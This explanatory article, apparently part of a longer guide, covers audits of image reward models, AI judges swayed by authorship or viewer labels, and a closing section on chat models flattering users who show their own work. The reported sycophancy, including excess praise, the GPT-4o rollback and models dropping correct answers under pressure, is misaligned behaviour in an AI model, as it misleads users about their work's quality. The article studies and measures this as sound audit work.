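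Cai and colleagues trace part of the gender gap to the annotators. In the public data behind HPSv2.0, annotators preferred the picture of a man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the picture of a woman for 11 of 18 activities, which could easily be chance.

### Following a score uphill

Rankings show which pictures a reward model scores higher. To find out what happens when a system pursues those scores, Abdel Magid and colleagues used *ReNO* (2024), a method for improving a generator's output without retraining the generator. An image generator starts from noise, a grid of random numbers, and different noise produces a different picture for the same prompt. The method searches for noise that leads to a higher score:

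1. The generator turns the noise and the prompt into a picture.
2. The reward model scores the picture.
3. The program works backwards through both models to calculate how a small change to each number in the noise would change the score. This set of rates is the gradient.
4. It shifts every number a little in the direction that raises the score, while a second term keeps the noise close to ordinary noise.
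5. The generator makes a new picture from the new noise, and the loop repeats.

As a formula, each round computes

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of (K + λ × R)

where R is the reward model's score, K is the term that keeps the noise ordinary and η is the step size. A positive λ raises the score and a negative one lowers it. If raising one number by 0.01 would raise the bracketed total by 0.002, the gradient for that number is 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the number goes up by 0.1.

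*ReNO* describes runs of 10 to 50 rounds. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100, so their pictures may have changed more than they would in ordinary use.

To test for racial bias, they needed pictures of people from several groups, made from prompts that don't mention race, such as one for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for noise that made the generator draw, say, a Black female doctor from that prompt. Then they ran the loop and classified the person before and after. The classifier compared the picture's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of real portraits, grouped by the sitters' self-reported race and gender.

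With HPS as the reward model, 89.2% of the pictures that began as non-White ended up classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For Black subjects alone, the share was more than 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Nearly all the pictures that began as White stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, according to the classifier.

The reward models seem to cause much of the shift. When the researchers ran the loop in reverse, lowering the score instead of raising it, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more people from other groups became Black. These generators mostly draw White people when a prompt doesn't mention race, and finding noise that produced anyone else took hundreds of steps, so almost any disturbance might send the picture back to that default. But if this explained the whole shift,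 lowering the score should have had the same effect as raising it.

The size of the shift is less certain, because the classifier relies on CLIP and HPS is a retrained version of CLIP. The loop could move a picture's embedding towards the White average without changing the face as much as the percentages suggest. Asking people to classify a sample of the pictures would show whether this happened.

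A second experiment used prompts for full-body photos of men and women doing ordinary things, such as eating a pizza or standing next to a sheep. An automatic classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and any above the lowest level counted as sexualised. PickScore raised the rate of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

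PickScore was one of the better reward models at following briefs for unattractive pictures, so a model that does well on one check still needs the others. Its training data, Pick-a-Pic, may be part of the cause, since Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in it.

### One face at seven levels of lightness

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) compares versions of the same face rather than different people. It uses 210 real photographs of faces and 54 artificial ones, with six altered copies of each. Three copies have darker skin and three have lighter skin, by up to 15 points on a standard 100-point lightness scale. The LAION predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward scored every version. Those that need a prompt received only "a photo".

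The shape of the curve from dark to light shows how a scorer treats skin tone. Suppose a face scores 5.60 when darkened, 5.50 unaltered and 5.40 when lightened. The scores fall steadily, so the scorer favours darker skin. If the scores are instead 5.41, 5.50 and 5.44, both changes lower the score and the curve is an inverted U. Xu measures the average drop in score on the two sides and the asymmetry between them, which is negative if the darker version scores higher and positive if the lighter one does.

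On the artificial faces, the LAION predictor had an asymmetry of −0.211 and no inverted U, which looks like a clear preference for darker skin. On the real photographs, the asymmetry was +0.032, much smaller and in the opposite direction. The unaltered photograph scored near the top, and lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score.

A predictor whose scores drop whether skin is lightened or darkened might still be reacting to skin in particular. Xu checked this with a placebo test, making the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor's penalty was 0.81 times its penalty for skin, and PickScore's was 1.22 times. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Xu concludes that these two scorers mainly penalise departures from the original photograph, wherever they occur, and calls this a fidelity preference.

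The placebo result supports him, but the estimate is imprecise. For the LAION predictor, the data are compatible with any ratio from 0.54 to 1.19, so the penalty outside the skin could be little more than half as large as the penalty on it. The conclusion also doesn't cover all kinds of alteration or all four scorers. PickScore gave higher scores to heavily blurred photographs, ImageReward gave higher scores to photographs with shifted colours, and HPSv2's scores hardly changed under any alteration.

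Xu's explanation for the artificial faces is weaker. He blames differences in how the generator, SDXL, draws lighter and darker skin. But each comparison is between versions of one picture, so differences between pictures should cancel out. Perhaps SDXL's faces were too bright or glossy to begin with, and darkening improved them. The faces also came from only three scenes, so unusual lighting in one scene could have had a large effect.

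### Why both audits can be right

Xu's method subtracts each photograph's own score before making comparisons. Suppose a scorer gave every portrait of a Black man 4.9 and every comparable portrait of a White man 5.4. If lightening or darkening the skin lowered each portrait's score by 0.1, both groups would produce the same inverted U. The method would miss the half-point gap between them, which is the kind of gap Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for.

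The two audits also change different things. A picture of a person of another race differs in hair and facial features as well as skin, and a shift of 15 points in lightness doesn't reproduce the differences in hair and facial features. Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against classifying people by skin tone, partly because the estimates varied with the lighting. Xu accepts that his results neither confirm nor refute theirs.

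His results suggest a possible weakness in their method, since all of their matched sets are artificial. If a preference for darker skin can vanish when a tester switches to photographs, a White-first ranking might change too. Repeating the rankings with real portraits matched for pose, clothing and lighting would test this, but nobody has published such a study.

### Attractive faces

Some gaps between groups may come from differences in attractiveness, which neither audit measured. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each group were real photographs. Of these two, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality.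 They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

The researchers then edited 40 facial traits one at a time. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. For the LAION predictor, which doesn't learn from choices between images, the strongest correlation was with blond hair, at 0.37. On real photographs, HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in its scores.

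Mannering and colleagues also ran the noise loop with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With one generator, average attractiveness, as estimated by a model trained on human ratings, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller run of 300 faces with several prompts, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age became younger. Abdel Magid and colleagues had found many women turning into men with ImageReward, so the direction of the shift depends on the reward model and probably on the prompt.

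Some developers reward attractiveness on purpose. For the portrait reward in Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues (not the team that ran the skin-tone audit) had people rate portraits for facial attractiveness and for realistic skin and hair. They give this reward extra weight when the prompt asks for a portrait. This suits someone who wants a flattering headshot better than someone who wants a picture of a tired night-shift nurse. Their evaluation covers image quality and public votes but doesn't break down the results by the age, race or gender of the people shown. Given what happened with HPSv2.1, tests of any reward for attractiveness should include that breakdown.

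Mannering and colleagues propose a correction for scores that developers didn't mean to depend on attractiveness:

corrected score = S + b × A + c

Here S is the original score, A is the estimated attractiveness, and b and c are numbers fitted to a sample of pictures. Suppose b is −2 and c is 0. A face with a score of 12.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 10.2, while a face with a score of 11.5 and an attractiveness of 0.4 drops only to 10.7 and moves ahead. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. It must be refitted to a new sample for each generator, and it inherits the biases of the people whose ratings defined attractiveness.

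*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared ratings of faces by 2,513 people with those of four general multimodal models: Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The models ranked faces in much the same order as people did but gave higher ratings, and the effects of ethnicity and gender varied from model to model. QOVES, a company that sells beauty advice, ran the study. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found that attractiveness also influenced multimodal models' decisions about people in 86.2% of the scenarios tested.

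### How selection enlarges a small gap

A small gap in average scores matters more when only the highest scores count, as on the museum website imagined earlier. The size of this effect depends on the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and group A's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than group B's. The table shows the share of each group that passes a cutoff.

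| Cutoff | Group B passes | Group A passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's median | 50% | 61.8% | 1.24 |
| Group B's top 10% | 10% | 16.3% | 1.6 |
| Group B's top 1% | 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| Group B's top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.6 |

The gap in scores is the same in every row, but the ratio of pass rates grows with stricter cutoffs because a bell curve falls off faster the further out it goes. Cai and colleagues measured a gap of 0.60 between men and women for HPSv2.0. With that gap, if the cutoff let through the top 1% of pictures of women, pictures of men would pass at about four times that rate. Some filters are much stricter, including a cutoff of 6.5 on the LAION predictor.

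Best-of-n selection works like a cutoff that rises with the number of candidates. With the same gap of 0.3 and half of the candidates showing people from each group, the winner comes from group A 58% of the time with two candidates, about 63% with ten and about 68% with a hundred. A team that generates more candidates hoping for a better picture therefore gets a more skewed selection.

Xu tested best-of-n selection with four candidates at a time. On the artificial faces, the LAION predictor's choices were 26.1 degrees darker on a standard scale of skin colour, about one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On the real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant. HPSv2's choices were 4.3 degrees lighter on the real photographs, although its scores had hardly changed with skin tone. It seems likely that the four candidates were versions of the same photograph.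 If so, they differed only in skin tone, and a tiny difference in score was enough to decide the choice. The effect would be smaller among candidates that also differ in pose and composition.

Cai and colleagues show how such a gap carries over into training. Their original video generator showed men in about 90% of clips when the prompt gave an ethnicity but no gender. Training on HPSv2.0 raised this to about 96%, while training on HPSv2.1 lowered it to about 61%. They also built a reward model that deliberately scores women higher, which lowered the share to about 65%. They argue that a neutral reward would have preserved the original imbalance. This approach may repair a generator, but the reward model is unsuitable for judging pictures because it is biased by design.

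### What a sound audit needs

An audit should include real photographs, because a result from artificial faces may reflect how one generator draws them. Artificial faces are still relevant. Mannering and colleagues point out that most of the reward models they tested learned only from AI-generated images, and that such models mostly score generated images in practice. The safest course is to test both and report the results separately, since the relevant result depends on whether a judge will be used to choose among SDXL portraits, for example, or to sort a museum's photographs.

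The audit also needs a control for damage done by editing. The best one applies the same edit somewhere irrelevant, as Xu did when he changed the lightness of everything but the skin. Some traits can't be edited cleanly. When Xu stretched and squeezed people's bodies, scores fell as the distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no relation to actual width (0.004). Because scores fell on both sides of the original, the distortion effect looked like a preference for average builds. He concluded that this method can't measure bias about body shape. In real photographs of 62 athletes, two scorers seemed to penalise certain builds, but the effect was no longer significant once he accounted for height, sex and sport.

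For best-of-n selection, the audit should compare the judge's choices with random choices from the same candidates. Suppose a generator makes ten pictures for a prompt about a doctor, and eight of them show a White person. Random selection would pick a White person 80% of the time. If the judge does so 87% of the time, it adds seven percentage points, and the rest of the imbalance comes from the generator. The prompt should stay neutral, since a judge's choices can also change with the stated identity of the viewer.

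An auditor who compares many groups will find some differences by chance. Xu's photographs covered seven groups, which makes 21 possible pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about one pair would look significant even if the scorer were unbiased. For the LAION predictor, the gap between East Asian and Indian faces looked significant (p = 0.014), but a single test across all seven groups found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.422). With only 30 faces per group, that test could easily have missed a real difference.

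## Checking whether labels about the maker or the viewer move the verdict

Besides the person in a portrait, a judge may react to information outside the picture, such as a note that a student painted it or that the viewer is a 24-year-old woman. Multimodal models are the most exposed to this framing effect because a user can write anything in the prompt. The LAION predictor receives only the image, so a label can change its score only if it is visible in the image, as a signature is.

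To measure the effect, a tester has the judge rate the same work with no label, with the true label and with a false one. Suppose a student's poster gets 6.5 with no label, 6.1 with "by a student" and 7.0 with "by a professional". The student label lowers the score by 0.4 points and the professional label raises it by 0.5, a difference of 0.9 between the two labels. The false label is essential because, if the tester only compared students' and professionals' posters under true labels, a gap might just mean that the professionals' posters were better.

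### Queneau's prose under GPT-4's name

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran this test on prose. *Exercises in Style*, by the French writer Raymond Queneau, retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took thirty of these from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney. For each style, GPT-4 wrote a rival version from Queneau's plainest telling and a short instruction. A judge then picked the passage that better matched the style.

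The judges were 556 people and 13 AI models. Each person saw the passages with one of three sets of labels: A and B, the true authors, or the authors swapped. In a second study, 14 models each wrote their own versions, and each model judged all of them against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges picked the AI passage.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
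| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The 13 models picked GPT-4's passage about 30% of the time with true labels and about 64% of the time with swapped labels, a shift of about 34 percentage points. Swapping changes both labels at once, since GPT-4's passage gains the human label and Queneau's loses it. A label on a single work might move a score by less.

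The shift is also a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the second study, swapping the labels changed the model's choice in 32.5% of comparisons. Since the net shift was 25.8 points, about 29% of choices moved towards the human label and about 3% moved away from it.

In the original test, only the human label included a famous writer's name. It read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The shifts were about as large as before, so fame can't explain the models' bias. They didn't repeat the test on people, so Queneau's reputation may account for part of the 13.7-point shift in people's judgments.

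One of the thirty styles, the lipogram, has a right answer because it bans a letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. Models picked GPT-4's faulty version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human. People picked it less often when it was labelled as human, with the rate falling from 39% to 18%, though only about thirty people saw each labelling.

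The models' written reasons changed with their choices. Wright spelled the Cockney version phonetically, and under the true labels one model praised its "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the same text had the AI label, another model called it "nearly incomprehensible". When a model in the second study discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched sides 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so they show how the bias appears in a critique, not what caused it.

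Haverals and Martin think that models absorbed a human prejudice. In the training text, the word "AI" may often appear next to criticism, and later training on people's preferences may teach models to defer to humans. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary how the models were trained. The idea also doesn't explain why the models' shift was two and a half times as large as people's. Perhaps models learned that readers slightly favour human work and almost always choose the option readers are more likely to prefer, which would turn a slight preference into a large one. People may also have paid less attention to the labels than the models did. Running the test on one model before and after preference training would show how much that training contributes.

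### Other labels and newer models

Labels still affect newer models' ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models rated sets of twenty story ingredients, such as events and characters, that they or other models had picked from a fixed list. Because the sets contained no newly written text, writing style could not reveal the source. On a seven-point scale, sets labeled "your own selection" averaged about 0.4 points more than sets labeled "another language model", regardless of which label was true. This result compares AI sources with each other and doesn't measure bias for or against human work.

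In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of labels on six older models. Each model chose between two stories, then chose again with the labels swapped. Labeling a story as human-written rather than AI-written gave it an advantage of 7 to 45 points, depending on the model. Labeling one writer educated and the other uneducated gave the educated writer an advantage of 8 points with GPT-4o and 74 with Qwen3-235B. The writer's gender made no consistent difference.

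A tester has to compare verdicts, because asking the judge to explain itself would not have exposed the problem. Five of the six models never mentioned the human or AI label in their reasons for choosing a story, and the sixth did so in 1.5% of cases.

The effect seems weaker where answers can be right or wrong. GPT-4o's preference for the human label was 16 points on stories but 6 on factual explanations. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people and three models to evaluate comments that contained logical fallacies. People trusted a comment more when it was labeled as human-written, while the models' evaluations stayed fairly stable. The lipogram shows that labels can still sway a judge when there is a right answer, but they probably affect judgments of taste more than judgments of logic.

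### Pictures: plenty of evidence on people, none on AI judges

People also rate pictures lower when they are labelled as AI-made. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* describes De Rooij's analysis of 191 measurements from experiments published between 2017 and 2024. As the title suggests, the bias extends to how people see colour and brightness. In *The AI Penalty*, Lee and Moshirnia simulated a copyright lawsuit and found that people rated the same picture lower in artistic merit when it was described as made by AI.

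Outside experiments, pictures often have no label, and viewers form their own beliefs about who made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied these beliefs in *Beauty Is Human*, using data from an online quiz. More than 11,000 readers of a blog guessed whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then named a favourite. The typical reader got 60% right.

Readers believed that a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other readers believed this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to everyone, Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 points. The difference was almost the same for AI-generated and human-made favourites. Among the readers who disliked AI art most, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 80% of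 those readers thought that a human had made it.

The quiz can't show whether people like a picture because they think a human made it or think a human made it because they like it. Since readers named a favourite last, they may have chosen among pictures they had already credited to humans. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing the source, and again people were more likely to answer "human" for poems they had rated higher. Hiding the labels from human raters therefore doesn't keep beliefs about the maker out of their ratings, and a judge trained on those ratings may learn some of that association.

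No published study appears to have given an AI judge the same picture or design with no label, a true label and a false one, and measured its verdict on quality. This includes labels that present the work as AI-made or human-made, by a famous or unknown artist, from a museum or an amateur, or by a student or a professional. The audit of museum art by Singh and colleagues didn't test this, because their models were given only the picture, without the artist's name.

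The closest study, *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025), asked models whether a named painter had made a painting. Pixtral-12B tended to accept the name even when it was random, while GPT-4.1-mini tended to reject it even when it was correct. The study didn't test whether a famous name leads models to rate a painting more highly.

There is some reason to expect labels about the maker or the viewer to move a judge's verdict. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 multimodal models score answers to questions about images, then replaced each image with a black rectangle. A judge that relied on the image should have cut its score almost to the minimum. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell 91% of the way to the minimum on average, but GPT-5.1's fell only 19%, which would take a score of 9 out of 10 down to about 7.5. These models were scoring written answers, not pictures,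 but a judge that relies so little on an image might be strongly influenced by a sentence about it.

Testers should use both human-made and AI-generated pictures and test each one twice, once labeled "human-made" and once labeled "AI-generated". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that label studies usually use only human-made items, so they can measure the effect of a label but not of the true source. With AI judges, those two effects may offset each other. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), models rated AI-generated images as more creative than sketches drawn by people, perhaps because the sketches were simpler. A truthful "AI-generated" label might cancel out that advantage, and a tester who used only true labels would then conclude that the judge was neutral.

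Museum catalogues often credit a picture to the "workshop of" or a "follower of" a famous painter. A tester could use these realistic labels to check whether the artist's fame changes the verdict, giving the same picture the master's name, the follower's credit or no name.

### Telling the judge who is looking

A label can also describe the viewer. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 31,220 photographs that 438 people had rated. The models judged each photograph's technical quality and overall appeal as positive, normal or negative, and chose the emotion it evoked from a list of eight. Some prompts opened with "As a", followed by a gender, an age range or a level of education, and others didn't. This opening asks the model to answer as that person, so a different answer isn't automatically a mistake.

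Li and colleagues use three measures:

- **Identity frequency disparity** compares how often each group gets each answer. If a model rates 60% of photographs positive as a woman and 50% as a man, each is five points from the overall 55%. The measure adds up such gaps, and zero means that every group gets the same mix of answers.
- **Normalised representation disparity** looks for gaps within one type of picture. If a model answers "fear" to 70 night scenes as a woman and to 30 as a man, women account for 70% of the fear, 20 points more than an equal share.
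- **The aesthetic alignment score** brings in the human raters. It shows whether a model's answers match one group's real ratings more closely than they match those of the other groups.

Only the last of these measures can distinguish a stereotype from a correct prediction. If men and women reacted differently to night scenes, a model that predicted this perfectly would score badly on the other two.

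Smaller models generally stereotyped more. In the InternVL2.5 family, identity frequency disparity fell steadily with size. On paintings from LAPIS, it fell from 0.47 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.20 for the 38-billion-parameter one. But Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.15, about three times as much as the similarly sized InternVL model with 8 billion. On the second measure, the largest InternVL model also showed a bigger gender gap than three of the smaller ones.

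When the prompt didn't mention gender, 17 of the 19 models matched women's reported emotions better than men's, but when it did, 17 matched men's better. Of the 15 models for which Li and colleagues list the changes, 13 matched women's answers less well when gender was mentioned. Gemini 2.0 Flash's match score, where 1 is perfect, fell by 0.38 for women and rose by 0.03 for men. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often predicted fear for women, younger people and people with less education.

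This suggests that we can separate personalisation from stereotyping by checking whether the added fact brings the verdict closer to the ratings of the people it describes. Li and colleagues accept that a recommendation system should treat different people differently. But if a photo app adds "the viewer is a woman" and its predictions of women's reactions get worse, it has only applied a stereotype. Most of the listed models did this when predicting emotions.

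Even an accurate group average can be a poor guide to one person. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men like a photograph. An app that predicts from gender alone will be wrong about 40% of each group. A person's own past ratings are better evidence. Jadhav and colleagues found that using a hundred of a person's ratings greatly improved predictions for artworks.

### Does the maker belong in the judgment?

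Some philosophers of art would object to the whole test because they think judging a work properly includes considering who made it. The usual example is forgery. In the late 1930s, a museum in Rotterdam bought *The Supper at Emmaus* as a rediscovered Vermeer, and experts admired it. After Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 to having painted it himself, few people still called it a masterpiece, although the painting had not changed.

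The philosopher Denis Dutton defended that change of mind in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), arguing that a work of art is partly an achievement and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. Inventing a way to paint light in the 1660s is a greater feat than copying it in the 1930s. Alfred Lessing had argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that a forgery lacks originality but need not look any worse. Haverals and Martin describe a similar divide in literary studies, where Roland Barthes announced "the death of the author" but experiments show that readers keep guessing at an author's intentions.

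Dutton and Lessing can both be right, because how a work looks and what its maker achieved are different questions. A picture looks equally balanced whoever made it, but it is a more remarkable achievement if the maker was twelve. An "AI-generated" label is relevant to judging the achievement, since making a fine engraving by hand takes a skill that typing a prompt for one does not.

The objection does little to excuse the models in the Queneau test, which had to say which passage better matched a style. Whether a text contains the letter "e", for instance, doesn't depend on who wrote it. The objection is stronger for the science-fiction exercise, where Queneau's invented words might seem inspired if a novelist wrote them and random if a machine did. But even there, the models were comparing how well two texts fitted a genre, not how much skill had gone into them.

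Whether it is right to make art with AI is a separate question from whether the art is good. A researcher writing in Scientific American describes three experiments, each with 100 participants, that asked separately how morally acceptable it was to make such art, or to earn money or prestige from it, and how much people liked the pictures. A magazine that refuses AI illustrations on principle should likewise exclude them in its entry rules rather than give them low scores for composition.

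The right labels depend on what the user wants to know:

| Question | Tell the judge | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How good does it look? | Nothing about the maker or the viewer | All such labels |
| Does it meet the brief? | The brief, including its intended audience | Who made it |
| How impressive an achievement is it? | Verified facts such as date, tools and the maker's age or training | Gender, fame and price |
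| Will this person like it? | The person's own ratings and stated tastes | Gender, age and education, unless they improve the match |
| How will the public react to it on display? | The label that the public will see | Everything else about the maker |

Only in the last row's case may a judge that shares the public's bias be useful. A gallery that plans to hang a picture with an "AI-generated" label may want to know how much the label will put visitors off. It should first check that the label affects the judge about as strongly as it affects people, since the effect on the models in the Queneau test was far stronger.

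### A blind protocol

The pixel-art benchmark by Hong and colleagues is a good example of blind judging. Each request to the judge, GPT-6 Astra, contains the task, the canvas and colour requirements and one anonymous artwork. Requests share no memory, so an earlier picture can't influence the next verdict. For a contest or a portfolio review, a fuller version would work like this:

1. Decide which question the judge has to answer, and write down the labels it permits.
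2. Remove signatures, watermarks, captions and other identifying details from the files, and replace the file names with random numbers. Delete remarks such as "I made this", which can also invite flattery.
3. Put each work in a new conversation, ask how it looks, and save the answer.
4. If achievement matters too, add the verified facts and ask for a second verdict. Keep the two verdicts separate.
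5. Test the judge on a separate set of works, giving each one no label, the true label and a false label in different conversations. Add an irrelevant sentence, such as "submitted on a Tuesday", to see how much any extra text moves the score. Never use false labels on real entries.
6. Report the average shift for each pair of labels, along with how often the verdict changes when nothing in the prompt does.

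If people are judging as well, the organiser should label every work or none. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research in which warnings on some items made the items without warnings seem more credible. A contest that labels only its AI-generated entries could give the unlabelled ones an advantage, including any whose makers did not disclose using AI.

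Removing the name doesn't hide the maker if the judge recognises the work. The models tested in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* were poor at recognising painters, even van Gogh and Dalí, but newer models may do better. The safest test uses unpublished work. With well-known pictures, the tester can ask the judge who made each one after its verdict, then separately analyse those it attributes correctly.

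## Checking whether a model flatters the person who shows it their work

When a user says "I made this" about a picture, the model learns that the person reading its verdict is also the maker. If it raises its score for that reason, it is being sycophantic, which means shifting its verdict towards what the user seems to want to hear. Anyone who asks a chat assistant to critique their own photograph or layout runs this risk.

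### How training on approval teaches praise

Developers train chat assistants partly on which of two answers people prefer, much as they train image generators with reward models based on which of two pictures people prefer. Suppose people pick a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. Under the standard formula for reward models, the flattering answer scores only 0.2 higher, but training can reward flattery in every conversation where praise is possible.

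Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of being chosen. But truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

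The same researchers ran the best-known early experiment on feedback. Five assistants of the time commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems, first with a neutral prompt and then with an added remark such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the neutral feedback. The feedback was usually more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and it became more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This measure can't separate a kinder tone from a higher opinion, so part of the effect may have been politeness.

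OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28 because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

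OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the trial results. Anyone choosing an AI critic could make the same mistake, because users are more satisfied when the critic flatters them.

Approval training explains only part of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from raw models that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. A remark such as "I think the answer is B" made even the raw models more likely to choose B. When the user objected to an answer, the raw models mostly kept it, while every version with further training gave it up more often.

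They also separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a remark moves it:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the remark − gap with the remark

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20. The gap in log probability is ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. After the remark, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.45, and the gap is −0.25. The remark shifted the gap by 1.35, more than its original size, so the answer flips. If the original gap had been 3, the same shift would have left the answer unchanged. A judge that seldom reverses a ranking may therefore still be easy to influence, so a tester should record how far the scores move as well as how often the order changes.

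### When praise is excessive

Praise isn't always flattery, since some work deserves it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count only the praise that exceeds what the contribution warrants, given how well that person could be expected to do:

warranted praise = α × sigmoid(β₀ + β × (quality − expected ability))

excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if that is negative

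An AI model finds the sentences that praise the user and rates how strong the praise is in each. Observed praise is the sum of these ratings. The researchers fitted the parameters α, β₀ and β to their own labels of which responses went too far. They calculate praise for the person, the effort and the result separately, then combine the three.

With invented values of 2, −2 and 4 for α, β₀ and β, a poster with a quality of 0.6 warrants praise of 2 × sigmoid(−0.8), or 0.62, if it comes from a beginner with an expected ability of 0.3. If it comes from a professional with an expected ability of 0.8, the warranted praise is 2 × sigmoid(−2.8), or 0.11. A response with 0.9 of praise exceeds the warranted amount by 0.28 for the beginner and 0.79 for the professional. Adjusting praise to expected ability is sensible for encouragement but bad for scoring, because the poster is equally readable whoever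 made it.

The table shows how often four models' responses contained excess praise when the user only stated an answer or idea, and when the user added "What do you think?"

| Model | No question | "What do you think?" | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% | 67.7% |

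The relative ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is uncertain. The paper reports an overall rate of 15.1% for GPT-5.4, but the model's rates in the two conditions average about 11%. People who labelled a sample of responses also found slightly more excess praise from Claude.

The subject made a much larger difference. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions, where answers are right or wrong, and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Claude also described the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "poetic, contemplative quality." Art critique has no answer key either, so it may well resemble moral reasoning more than chemistry. However, the study didn't include pictures.

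Asking another chat model whether a critique was too kind is a weak check for flattery. The researchers compared their measure and a GPT-5.4 judge with the labels of two experienced schoolteachers. Their measure had an AUROC of 0.843 and the GPT-5.4 judge 0.699, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Pressure on models that look at pictures

Two studies tested how multimodal models respond to pressure, but they used questions that have right answers. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) asks 2,003 questions about 751 images, such as how many bananas are in a picture. It asks each question without a hint, with a true hint and with a false one. The false hint turned a right answer into a wrong one on 5% of all questions for GPT-5, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for the small model Janus-Pro-7B.

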